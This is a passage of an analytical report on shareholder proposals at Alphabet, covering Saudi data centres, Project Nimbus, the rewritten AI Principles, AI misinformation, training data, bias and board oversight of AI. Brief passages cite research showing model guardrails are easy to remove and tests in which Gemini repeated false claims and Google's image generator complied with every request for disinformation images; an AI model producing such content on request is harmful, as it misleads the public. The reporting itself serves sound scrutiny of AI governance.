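Trillium's *Alphabet Inc* (2023) sets out an earlier proposal, which asked for more quantitative and qualitative information about the same algorithms. It suggested reporting how they target and deliver ads, how often they make errors, and how they affect users' speech and experiences. The proposal left the details to management, so Alphabet could have complied without publishing anything very revealing. But error rates, unlike a policy statement, would have given outsiders something to check. Google's public ad library, opened that spring, lets people look up the ads a company has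 run, but it doesn't show how often the algorithms make errors.

### Data centres and conflict zones

Other proposals concern the customers and governments that use Google's technology. The first of these address where Google locates its data centres, since a government can more easily pressure a company with servers and staff on its territory.

In December 2020 Google announced a cloud region, a cluster of data centres, in Saudi Arabia under a deal with the state oil company Aramco. SumOfUs (2023), a campaign group now called Ekō, asked for a report on data centres in countries of significant human rights concern. The proposal also named Indonesia, Qatar and India, but the group was most worried about Saudi Arabia. Saudi agents had recruited Twitter employees to spy on dissidents' accounts, and in December 2022 a US court sentenced one of them to more than three years in prison. SumOfUs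 feared that a data centre in Saudi Arabia would be easier to infiltrate than a company in San Francisco.

Google said it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment of the Saudi project and had acted on the findings. It would not publish the assessment, name the assessor or describe what it had changed. Thirty-nine human rights organisations asked to see the assessment. SumOfUs reports that none of them received anything, and that the board still argued Alphabet had already substantially done what the proposal asked.

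The filers wanted to know what the assessor found and how Google responded, but Google had not published the study, as far as the public record shows. The UN principles call for formal reporting when a company's operations risk severe harm to human rights. Google had a fair reason to withhold some details, because a full account of its defences could help the government they were meant to keep out. But it could have named the assessor and summarised the findings without revealing much, as it had with the celebrity tool.

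Access Now, a digital rights group, urged shareholders to support the proposal. Alphabet did not answer questions from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre about the 2023 human rights proposals (*Alphabet did not respond to information request concerning 2023 AGM shareholder proposals*, 2023). SumOfUs calculated that 57.6 per cent of independent investors backed the same request in 2022. In 2023 it received 13.1 per cent of all votes, below the 15 per cent threshold for a second vote, and the Saudi region opened that November.

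Two years later, in 2025, a proposal from Zevin Asset Management widened the subject from data centres to customers. It asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers in conflict-affected and high-risk areas use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in ways that contribute to human rights harms. The report would also consider whether the company needed further safeguards.

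Some of Zevin's examples were stronger than others. Zevin cited the Saudi data centres, surveillance technology on the US–Mexico border, and Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. It also accused Alphabet of supporting Semptian, a Chinese company that helps its government monitor the internet, but the news report behind that claim describes a much less direct connection, through a technology foundation that Google helped to lead.

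The board again cited its Human Rights Program. It added that Google has published data since 2010 on government requests for user information and content removal, and that it shares many removal requests with Lumen, a research archive at Harvard. These disclosures are relevant to one of Zevin's examples, the removal of YouTube videos at Russia's request, but not to the others. Zevin was mostly asking about governments that buy from Google, and the data covers only the requests that governments make to it. An army that rents computing power from Google and analyses its own data would not appear in the figures.

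PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas* puts support for the proposal at 4.5 per cent, below the lowest resubmission threshold. One fund manager in PRI's database, Kutxabank Gestión of Spain, declared that it would vote for the advertising assessment and against this one. Other investors evidently made the same distinction, since the advertising proposal received three times as much support on the same ballot.

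### The revised AI Principles

The board also told Zevin that Google's AI Principles guided its work with customers. Google had rewritten those principles two months before the proxy statement came out.

The originals date from June 2018. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google responded with seven objectives and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out

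- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the whole list. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align AI with user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

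The new version still mentions human rights, but it no longer names anything that Google will refuse to build. An outsider can judge whether a product is a weapon much more easily than whether the company's oversight is "appropriate". The old list also had exceptions and vague terms, and it did not stop Google from signing the Nimbus contract in 2021. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that Google's conduct changed that February, though the company gave up a public commitment that critics could hold it to.

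The change also undercut the board's earlier assurances. When Alphabet (2024) opposed a proposal on AI-generated misinformation, it pointed to the applications it would not pursue, including technologies likely to cause overall harm. It dropped that commitment less than a year later. In 2026 the board wrote that the principles first published in 2018 "continue to guide" its vision of AI, without mentioning the removal.

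Investors used the revision to make different arguments. SHARE argued that the rollback might affect Alphabet's ability to keep its advertising from harming people. That argument is weak for the pledges on weapons and surveillance, though the dropped promise about overall harm has some bearing on ads. SHARE's letter is also inconsistent, since it quotes the 2018 pledge on international law as a current commitment and later describes the removal of pledges from the same list. Investors concerned with government customers argued more convincingly that if Google no longer rules out certain uses in advance, it has to rely more on its contracts and its board to limit how its technology is used.

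### Government use of cloud and AI

Zevin filed another proposal, Proposal 11, in 2026. The 2025 proposal had focused on harm to people in conflict zones. This time Zevin requested a report on the operational, reputational, regulatory and legal risks to Alphabet from gaps in its control of customer and user data, including how those gaps could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. The report no longer had to come from an independent third party. The changes were probably meant to win over investors who care mainly about financial risk.

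The proposal's main example of government use is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon share. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights, use the service for any "invasive" purpose, or do anything that can cause death or serious harm. Zevin argued that Google appears to have accepted contract terms that conflict with this policy, because they limit Google's power to restrict what a government does with the service.

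The proposal relies here on an October 2025 investigation by *The Guardian*. The newspaper reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. It also reported that if a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company would secretly alert Israel through a coded payment that indicated which country was involved. Google denied evading its legal obligations and has long maintained that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

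Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the contract or knowing how Israel uses the service. But *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that before Google signed the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations. So people inside Google took the risk Zevin describes seriously.

Marcela Pinilla, Zevin's director of sustainable investing, said investors want to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that more than 40 investors joined the campaign and asked to meet management after the board opposed the proposal. Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim faith-based firm in the group, fears that such government contracts will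 put off talented recruits, and says that many students have pledged not to work for Alphabet.

The coalition's members manage $1.15 trillion between them, but they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company. At the June share price, that is about six million shares. The proposal received 744 million votes, so nearly all its support must have come from investors outside the coalition.

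One of them was Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. It announced before the meeting that it would vote for Proposal 11 against the board's advice. The fund is a mainstream investor with stakes in thousands of companies, so its backing showed that concern had spread beyond religious and responsible-investment groups. The coalition still did not expect to win, but it hoped the pressure would lead to a proper review.

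The board answered that Alphabet already had strong privacy controls and published enough about them. Alphabet (2026) cited product reviews, security certifications, a risk council for Google Cloud and procedures for resisting unlawful government demands for customers' data. It pointed again to its figures on government requests, and to its annual report on responsible AI and its filings under the Digital Services Act.

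Zevin's proposal gave the board some reason to answer with a list of controls. It mixed questions about government customers with complaints about ordinary privacy, and cited a $425 million jury verdict over data that Google collected after users had switched tracking off. The board's list is relevant to those complaints, although the verdict suggests that the controls have sometimes failed.

The board's reply about government customers does not address the question, much like its reply the year before. Most of the measures protect a customer's data from outsiders and from Google, but Zevin was worried about what the customer does with the data. The board stresses that Google Cloud only processes customers' data and may not use it for its own purposes. This protects customers' privacy, but it also suggests that Google may see little of what they do, which is what Pinilla was asking about.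 The board did not mention Nimbus or explain whether Google can enforce its acceptable use policy against a government.

Microsoft's experience suggests that a company can disclose more. In 2023, after a request from shareholders, it published a law firm's human rights assessment of the cloud and AI products it licenses to US law enforcement. It also opened an investigation after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. In September 2025 it enforced its terms by cutting off some services to the unit, and it announced the decision publicly. Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the problem, so its own monitoring is not a good example for other companies.

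Proposal 11 received 6.0 per cent support, or an estimated 18.5 per cent with the Class B votes removed. That was slightly better than Zevin's result in 2025, and the Norwegian fund's announcement and the new wording may both have helped. The proposal cleared the 5 per cent threshold for a first vote, so it could return in 2027. But Alphabet could argue that it covers substantially the same subject as the 2025 proposal on conflict zones. If that argument succeeded, this would count as a second vote, and the proposal would fall well short of the 15 per cent required.

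## What have investors asked about AI-generated falsehoods and training data?

Shareholders have also asked about the AI models themselves, chiefly about the falsehoods they produce and the data used to train them. The board opposed all of these proposals, and support ranged from less than 0.5 per cent to 17.6 per cent.

| Year | Lead filer | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---:|
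| 2024 | Arjuna Capital | AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% |
| 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Data used to train AI | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Inspire Investing | Religious and political bias in generative AI | 0.46% |
| 2026 | Vancity | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Data used to train AI | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Inspire Investing | Water use and AI | 1.5% |

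### Two requests about misinformation

A chatbot predicts which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a fluent sentence that is false. Developers call such errors hallucinations. People can also use generative AI, which makes text, images and video on request, to deceive others. Investors have asked Alphabet about both problems.

Arjuna Capital, a responsible-investment manager, led the first proposal in 2024 and filed similar ones at Microsoft and Meta. Its co-filers at Alphabet included Open MIC, a non-profit that runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies, and Ekō, which had earlier asked about the Saudi data centres. Their request, in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), was for an annual report on

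- the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from its role in spreading misinformation and disinformation through generative AI;
- the steps it planned to take to remedy the harm;
- how it would measure whether those steps worked.

The filers cared most about measurement. Open MIC's *Generative AI & Disinformation* (2024) accepts that Alphabet has policies and guardrails, but argues that investors cannot tell how well they work without knowing the metrics behind them. It adds that "no guardrail is effective at every speed." Open MIC wanted Alphabet to test its AI against the company's own standards and report its findings each year.

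The proposal itself asked for slightly less than that. Alphabet could have complied by describing its methods, without publishing a single error rate.

In 2026, Vancity instead asked the board to commission a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do against false information, and to give shareholders a summary. An outside assessor would have been more independent than a company reporting on itself. But Vancity did not ask for an annual report or for any measure of whether the existing steps work.

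Its wording was also looser. Vancity's supporting arguments are about generative AI, but the request covers "false information on the platform", without specifying which of Alphabet's platforms. Read literally, it could include every video on YouTube. Vancity also suggests ways to "detect and eliminate" false information, which may have worried investors who do not want Google to police what people say. This could explain part of the fall in support from 17.6 to 9.3 per cent, although other proposals lost support over the same period. Excluding Class B votes, the proposal received about 29 per cent support.

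### How good was the evidence?

Arjuna's most striking figure was the 27 per cent hallucination rate of Google's Palm chat system, the highest of any system tested. The figure came from a November 2023 *New York Times* report on tests by Vectara, a start-up that sells tools for making AI more reliable. Vectara asked each system to summarise short documents using only the facts they contained, then checked the summaries for invented details. OpenAI's best model invented something in about 3 per cent of its summaries.

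The figure was accurate, but it applied to summaries rather than answers to the questions people usually ask a chatbot. It was also out of date by the time shareholders voted, because Google had replaced Palm with Gemini. In early 2025, one Gemini model had the lowest rate in Vectara's ranking, 0.7 per cent. Such rapid change is a good reason to want a report every year.

Arjuna also cited research from Princeton, Virginia Tech and Stanford that found companies' guardrails were easier to remove than developers seemed to believe. The proposal named Alphabet as one of the companies relying on such guardrails, but the researchers had experimented on models from OpenAI and Meta.

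The warnings about elections proved too pessimistic for 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and concluded that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

Two years later, Vancity relied heavily on NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on ten false claims, presenting each claim as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone trying to spread it. Gemini repeated the false claim in response to 5 of the 30 prompts, or nearly 17 per cent.

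That was the second-lowest failure rate of the ten chatbots, and less than half the average of 35 per cent. Vancity mentioned neither fact. However, Gemini had done better a year earlier, failing on only two prompts. Over that year, chatbots in general stopped declining to answer questions about the news, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. The test used so few prompts that one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points, so the year-to-year change is only a rough guide.

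NewsGuard also tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, with 30 requests for images that supported false claims, and it complied with all of them. This is a weakness, since the tool could have refused, but the test doesn't measure how often ordinary users come across false images.

Better evidence was available from an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found significant problems in 76 per cent of Gemini's answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and ranked Gemini last of the four assistants tested. Two months earlier, it had come second of ten in NewsGuard's audit. Results evidently depend a great deal on the test, so a company that reports on itself should explain its choice of test.

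Vancity listed four lawsuits over falsehoods from Google's AI. Three fit that description:

- In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's models falsely linked him to serious crimes.
- In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric claims that it lost business after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.
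- In Brazil, a court ordered Google to pay damages, according to the newspaper *Valor*.

The fourth, in Washington, DC, does not fit because Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, mainly complains that AI Overviews use its journalism without consent and reduce its readership.

These suits could be important even though there are few of them. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Arjuna pointed out in 2024 that many lawyers doubt it covers text a company's own AI has written. AI Overviews had two billion monthly users by mid-2025, so even a very low error rate would produce many false statements about real people and businesses.

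### What did the board's answers measure?

In 2024 the board replied that Alphabet already had the policies it needed. The company restricted what its models could generate, banned misuse and had people attack the models to find their faults. A button in Gemini let users check an answer against Google Search. The reply also had a section on elections, which included a rule that election advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content. The board gave no figures for how well these measures worked.

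Alphabet's 2026 reply to Vancity has more technical detail but no longer discusses elections. The company conceded that language models "occasionally" produce incorrect outputs, without giving a rate, and listed its defences.

Google uses adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make a model break its rules. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 of these exercises in 2025. That count reflects the effort Google puts into testing, but it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded or whether fewer succeeded after engineers made changes.

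Another was SynthID, a hidden watermark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video that software can detect. It can help expose a fake photograph passed off as real. It doesn't help people recognize a false AI Overview, because they already know that AI wrote it and SynthID marks true and false content alike. The board did not report how reliably the watermark survives editing, which would be one measure of its effectiveness.

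The FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, is the item that most clearly measures accuracy. The tests check how well models answer factual questions from memory, with a search engine, and about images, and whether they stay faithful to a given document. When the leaderboard opened in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8 per cent. The questions are deliberately hard, so this does not mean that three in ten everyday answers are wrong. The board named the leaderboard but left out Gemini's top score.

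The board also cited two European filings. One, the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, covers disinformation. The other, Google's report under the EU's disinformation code, contains many figures, mostly counts of enforcement actions such as blocked ads. In January 2025 Google told the European Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it was leaving the code's fact-checking commitments. The board's reply did not mention this.

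By 2026 Alphabet could point to one good test of accuracy, but Arjuna and Open MIC still didn't know whether its precautions were reducing harm to the public. A benchmark measures how a model does on a fixed set of questions. To answer the filers' question, Alphabet would need to track errors in the answers people actually receive.

Google already does something similar for YouTube. Since 2021 it has published an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, based on a sample checked by human reviewers. Checking the accuracy of AI Overviews would be harder because reviewers would have to research each claim, but Google could afford it.

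### The data that trains the models

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) filed the best-supported AI proposal of 2026, which received 12.3 per cent of the vote, or about 38 per cent excluding Class B votes. Its 2025 proposal received 12.37 per cent, second only to the one on targeted advertising, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

This is surprising, because NLPC is a conservative group that campaigns against "woke" companies, and its proposals usually fail badly. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) reports 23 NLPC proposals in the first half of 2024, with average support of 3.9 per cent. Most of the votes in favour at Alphabet must have come from institutions that rarely side with NLPC.

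The wording of NLPC's request helps explain its success. NLPC asked for an annual report on the risks that "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI poses to Alphabet's operations and finances, and to public welfare. The report would also cover what Alphabet does about those risks and how it measures the effectiveness of its efforts. This is almost exactly Arjuna's 2024 request, with training data in place of misinformation, so an investor who had voted for Arjuna's proposal could easily vote for NLPC's.

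Training data also poses a financial risk. Developers train large models on enormous collections of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Some of this material is personal or copyrighted, and removing the influence of particular works from a finished model is very difficult. In April 2024 a group of visual artists sued Google, alleging that it had trained its Imagen image generator on billions of copyrighted images without permission. They asked the court to order Google to destroy its copies of their work. Google said it would refute the claims.

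A case against Anthropic, a rival AI developer, shows how much such a dispute can cost. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The amount depended on how it had obtained its data, which is what NLPC wants Alphabet to disclose. Google has also faced several suits over training data.

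NLPC made surprisingly little use of such cases. Its list of "past abuses" includes a settlement over tracking in Chrome's private browsing mode, the retention of third-party cookies, and Google's ties to US intelligence agencies, none of which is about training AI. A more relevant case is an inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator into whether Google assessed the privacy risks, as EU law may have required, before it used Europeans' personal data to develop one of its models.

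NLPC's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2025) does more to connect data with AI. It notes that Google changed its privacy policy to let its models train on publicly available information, and that the company uses material from its own services, such as YouTube. It argues that stricter privacy could win customers from competitors. The letter also discusses government censorship and mass surveillance, but most of it is about privacy, lawsuits and the value of the shares. NLPC's fear that governments will exploit Google's data is close to the concern behind Zevin's proposals, though the two groups agree on little else.

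The board replied to NLPC that Google tracks the origin and use of data for all of its AI models and applications in an internal system it calls "auditable". These records would be useful in a legal dispute, but knowing where a text came from does not settle whether Google had a right to use it. The board also did not say who audits the system or what they have found. A published summary of the records could address much of the proposal, and EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

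The board also pointed to a control that lets publishers keep their websites out of Google's AI training. This concession is real but limited. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind vice-president, testified in an antitrust case that Google could still use content from publishers who had opted out to train AI products within Search. To keep material out of AI Overviews, publishers had to use other controls, which also restricted how their sites appeared in ordinary search results. In 2026 the board described the opt-out again without mentioning the exception for Search.

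Otherwise the board gave almost the same answer in both years, but it softened a few of its promises. In Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), it wrote that the company's controls on training data "ensure compliance" with ethical standards and legal requirements. A year later it wrote only that the controls were "in line with" them. It also wrote in 2025 that "all of our AI work" followed Google's security framework, then shortened this to "our AI work" in 2026. Lawyers probably made these edits, which needn't mean that anything changed inside Google. Neither reply included any results showing that the controls work.

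### Bias in generative AI

Like NLPC's proposal on the same ballot, Inspire Investing's 2025 proposal came from the political right. It received 57 million votes in favour and 12.4 billion against, according to Equibles, a website that reproduces company filings. Even without any Class B votes, its support was only about 1.5 per cent.

Inspire asked how the board oversees the risk of "bias against religion (including religious views) or political views" in generative AI, and whether "such discrimination" might affect people's constitutionally protected civil rights. NLPC had asked about any kind of data misuse against anyone, while Inspire singled out two kinds of bias. By writing "such discrimination", Inspire also came close to assuming that the bias exists. Unlike NLPC, it did not ask what Alphabet does about the problem or how the company measures success.

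The reference to constitutional rights was another weakness. The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and religious freedom restrain governments and mostly do not apply to a private company's chatbot. Alphabet could have truthfully answered that it had violated no such rights without addressing bias.

Inspire's supporting statement probably put off other investors too. It attacked policies against "misinformation" and "hate speech" as censorship, and cited Arjuna's 2024 proposal as an example of the pressure behind them. That meant it also criticized the votes of shareholders who had supported Arjuna's proposal. Glass Lewis, which backed NLPC's proposal, opposed Inspire's.

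The complaint had some substance. In February 2024 Gemini generated pictures of black American founding fathers and of Nazi-era soldiers from several ethnic groups. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people and said it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. Open MIC had cited Gemini's failure that year as a financial risk. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 per cent in a day during the controversy, but had more than recovered by the June meeting.

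Researchers have also tested language models for political bias. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 models, and most of their answers were left of centre. Questionnaires are a crude test because people seldom ask a chatbot to fill one in, but they show that researchers can study political bias without taking a side.

The board replied that it aims for neutral design and publishes model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses, limits and test results. It cited the cards for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Imagen 3, which cover what the board calls representational harms, such as stereotyping. It gave no results for religious or political bias and did not mention the founding fathers. This answer was no better than the one NLPC received, but the proposal won so few votes that the board had little reason to improve on it.

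Investors therefore seem to have judged the request more than the politics of whoever filed it. In 2026 two other conservative proposals, on viewpoint diversity and politicised content moderation, received about 0.2 per cent each, while support for NLPC's held steady. A proposal that addressed bias in general and requested test results might have done much better than Inspire's. In 2026 Inspire instead asked how Alphabet's water use serves shareholders as its AI business grows. The board replied that it already publishes water figures for each data centre location, and the proposal received 1.5 per cent.

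### Can these proposals return?

NLPC's proposal did relatively well but may not return to the ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it among those that can return in 2027, but this appears to be a mistake. Shareholders have now voted on it twice within five years, so the current rule allows Alphabet to exclude it for winning less than 15 per cent of the vote.

Vancity's position is less certain. If its proposal counts as a new subject, 9.3 per cent is above the 5 per cent it needed. If it counts as substantially the same subject as Arjuna's, 2026 was the second vote and Vancity's proposal also fell short of 15 per cent. Alphabet may include both proposals anyway, as it has rarely tried to keep proposals off the ballot.

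## Who on Alphabet's board is responsible for AI?

Alphabet says the whole board is responsible for AI. Neither of the committees that oversee risk has AI in its written duties, and investors have twice asked Alphabet to change that. A proposal led by Trillium received 7.4 per cent support in 2024, and SHARE's received 3.7 per cent in 2026.

### What a committee charter does

A board does much of its detailed work in committees. Alphabet's full board met eight times in 2025, while its audit committee met thirteen times. The board gives each committee a charter that sets out what the committee must oversee, who may sit on it and what powers it has. Under Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, for example, the committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, see all the company's records and hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense.

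Investors want AI named in a board committee's charter because the committee should then discuss it regularly, even in a year when nothing has gone wrong, and shareholders can blame its members if they neglect it. Shareholders already seem to use committee roles in this way. Excluding Class B votes, John Hennessy and Frances Arnold had the lowest support of Alphabet's ten directors in 2026, at an estimated 53.8 and 69.0 per cent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. They are the only members of the governance committee, so many investors were probably protesting against the share structure. Shareholders who are unhappy with the oversight of AI have no such obvious director to vote against.

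A charter can also matter in court. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors, and in 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. The judge noted that Boeing's audit committee oversaw risk but that its charter did not mention safety. The evidence also showed that the board had no regular process for discussing safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. A board that can show it often discusses AI would be in a much stronger position, even if its charters don't mention it.

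### The 2024 proposal

Investors had complained about Alphabet's committees for years. Some argued in an early letter to shareholders for a separate board committee on human rights risks. The board did not create one, but in 2020 it added civil and human rights to the duties of its Audit and Compliance Committee.

The proposal in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) questioned whether the same committee could properly oversee privacy, content, transparency and AI. It received 8.4 per cent support, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of mainly religious investors.

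The first proposal to focus on AI oversight came a year later. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) lists the Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund as lead filer, with co-filers including Benedictine nuns from Baltimore and from Mount St. Scholastica in Kansas. The filers wanted the charter to make the Audit and Compliance Committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles".

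Trillium argued that Google had become less cautious than its principles implied. It cited a report that Google was testing AI tools to give life advice, and another that its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, behaved erratically after Google connected it to users' email and documents. Neither report showed that the board had failed to do its job. The filers' stronger argument was that they could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between the principles and the company's financial goals.

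The proposal would have given three part-time directors a duty that is hard to fulfill. They can check that management has a working system but can hardly ensure that every team follows it. The proposal also tied the committee's duty to a set of principles that Google could rewrite, as it did in February 2025. If the board had adopted the proposal, the committee would now be enforcing a much weaker version, unless it had objected to the change.

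The board replied that the Audit and Compliance Committee already oversaw AI. The charter's broad list of risks covered the subject, and senior managers regularly reported to the committee on new AI technology. The board added that whether the charter named a topic did not indicate how much attention the committee gave it. That is fair, but it also suggests that the amendment would have placed very little burden on Alphabet. EdenTree, a British fund manager, supported the proposal partly because it would "codify AI oversight already being performed by the audit committee", according to PRI. The proposal received 7.4 per cent of the vote against a practical ceiling of about 32 per cent, so a little under a quarter of outside votes backed it.

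### The charters before and after October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the board split the committee's duties between a renamed Audit Committee and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. Alphabet had agreed to create the new committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that SHARE's proposal prompted the new committee, but the settlement came first.

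The old charter covered Alphabet's "major risk exposures" and listed many examples, including "civil and human rights". The revised Audit Committee charter makes that committee responsible for risks related to "financial matters" and to "our operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity". Under its charter, the new Risk and Compliance Committee helps the board oversee "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and compliance with the law. The table shows where each subject on the old list went, with AI added for comparison.

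| Subject | Charter before October 2025 | Charter since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Audit and Compliance | Audit |
| Operations | Audit and Compliance | Audit; Risk and Compliance |
| Law, regulation and reputation | Audit and Compliance | Risk and Compliance |
| Data privacy and security | Audit and Compliance | Neither; Alphabet assigns it to the full board |
| Competition | Audit and Compliance | Neither |
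| Sustainability | Audit and Compliance | Neither |
| Civil and human rights | Audit and Compliance | Neither |
| AI | Not named | Neither |

SHARE calls the removal of civil and human rights from the list a rollback. The board has some defence, because the table shows that competition was removed too. Alphabet had just settled an antitrust lawsuit, so the board can hardly have meant to stop overseeing competition. It evidently expected the general wording to cover the specific subjects.

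The new wording covers competition better than human rights, because antitrust is a matter of law and the new committee oversees legal compliance. A company can contribute to human rights harm without breaking any law that applies to it, for example by selling computing power to a government that spies on its critics. The old wording named human rights explicitly, but under the new wording the committee is responsible for such harm only if someone sees it as a policy, reputational or other risk to Alphabet.

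Under its charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee also "shall not be responsible for oversight of any risks" that the board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet maintains that the full board oversees AI, so the clause, read literally, could exclude AI from the new committee's responsibilities. The clause is probably meant only to avoid duplicated work, and Alphabet does tell shareholders that the committee deals with AI. But the charter doesn't settle the point, which supports SHARE's case for clearer wording.

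### What SHARE asked for

SHARE wanted the Audit Committee's charter to give it "formal oversight" of the responsible development and deployment of AI, and of AI-related risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would discuss significant matters with the full board, including AI strategy, regulation and how well Alphabet carried out its AI policies.

This request was more modest than Trillium's, because the committee would decide for itself which matters were significant and would not have to ensure that management did anything. It was also harder to weaken, since Google can rewrite its AI Principles but not international human rights standards.

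SHARE's choice of the Audit Committee was odd. The board had just narrowed that committee's duties to finance and infrastructure and given most of the wider risks to the Risk and Compliance Committee, which looks like a more natural fit for AI. SHARE knew about the change and complained about it in its proposal. It also claimed there that Alphabet had removed human rights from both committees' charters, but the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter was new, so nothing could have been removed from it. In its later letter to shareholders, SHARE referred more loosely to adding AI to the "relevant" charters, but the resolution on the ballot still named the Audit Committee.

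The choice may matter little in practice, because the same three directors make up both committees. Roger Ferguson, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, chairs both. The others are Marty Chávez, of the investment firm Sixth Street, and Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce.

### The board's case

In Alphabet's 2026 opposing statement, the board mainly argues that AI is too important to leave to one committee. It says that AI strategy is "regularly and extensively covered at full Board meetings", so every director shares responsibility for it. This is persuasive as far as strategy goes, because Alphabet is spending enormous sums on AI and it would be strange for three directors to settle that among themselves. Directors can also follow the work of committees they don't sit on, since Alphabet's *Corporate Governance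 Guidelines* allow them to attend any committee's meetings.

Overseeing risk, however, is different from setting strategy. It involves reading test results and incident reports, asking why a problem recurred, and checking later that it was fixed. A board that meets eight times a year and has the rest of Alphabet's business to discuss will struggle to do much of this, which is why boards delegate such work to committees.

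The board answers that three committees share the detailed work. Their roles in AI are uneven:

- The Risk and Compliance Committee deals with AI "as needed", when it bears on one of the broad kinds of risk in its charter.
- The Audit Committee looks after finance and infrastructure, which would include the cost and reliability of data centres.
- The Compensation Committee oversees leadership development, including "AI talent".

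Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter* covers pay, leadership and the workforce, so that committee does little for the people SHARE was worried about. Keeping good AI researchers matters to the business, but it doesn't limit what they build. The Risk and Compliance Committee is therefore left to deal with most harms to users, and it does so only "as needed".

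In 2024 the board told shareholders that the Audit and Compliance Committee regularly received management's reports on AI. In 2026 it did not say that any committee did. The reports may well continue, but shareholders now know less about who receives them.

The board also argues that broad wording keeps the committees "nimble and flexible", a phrase it had used against Trillium. This is its weakest argument. Both charters let the committees take up unlisted subjects, so adding AI would not prevent them from responding to something new. But this freedom also means that either committee could already examine AI and human rights without an amendment.

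Finally, the board points to its technical expertise. Hennessy won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Arnold won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Page and Brin founded Google, and Pichai has run it since 2015. But none of these five sits on the Audit Committee or the Risk and Compliance Committee. Among those committees' members, Chávez is the closest to an AI specialist, having written his doctorate on expert systems, an early form of AI.

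So the expertise argument favours keeping AI with the full board, and it counts against SHARE's claim that the Audit Committee would bring specialised knowledge. But the directors who know most about Google's AI include the chief executive and the two controlling shareholders, who would be judging a strategy they helped to set. Independent directors are supposed to judge it with more detachment.

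### SHARE's reply

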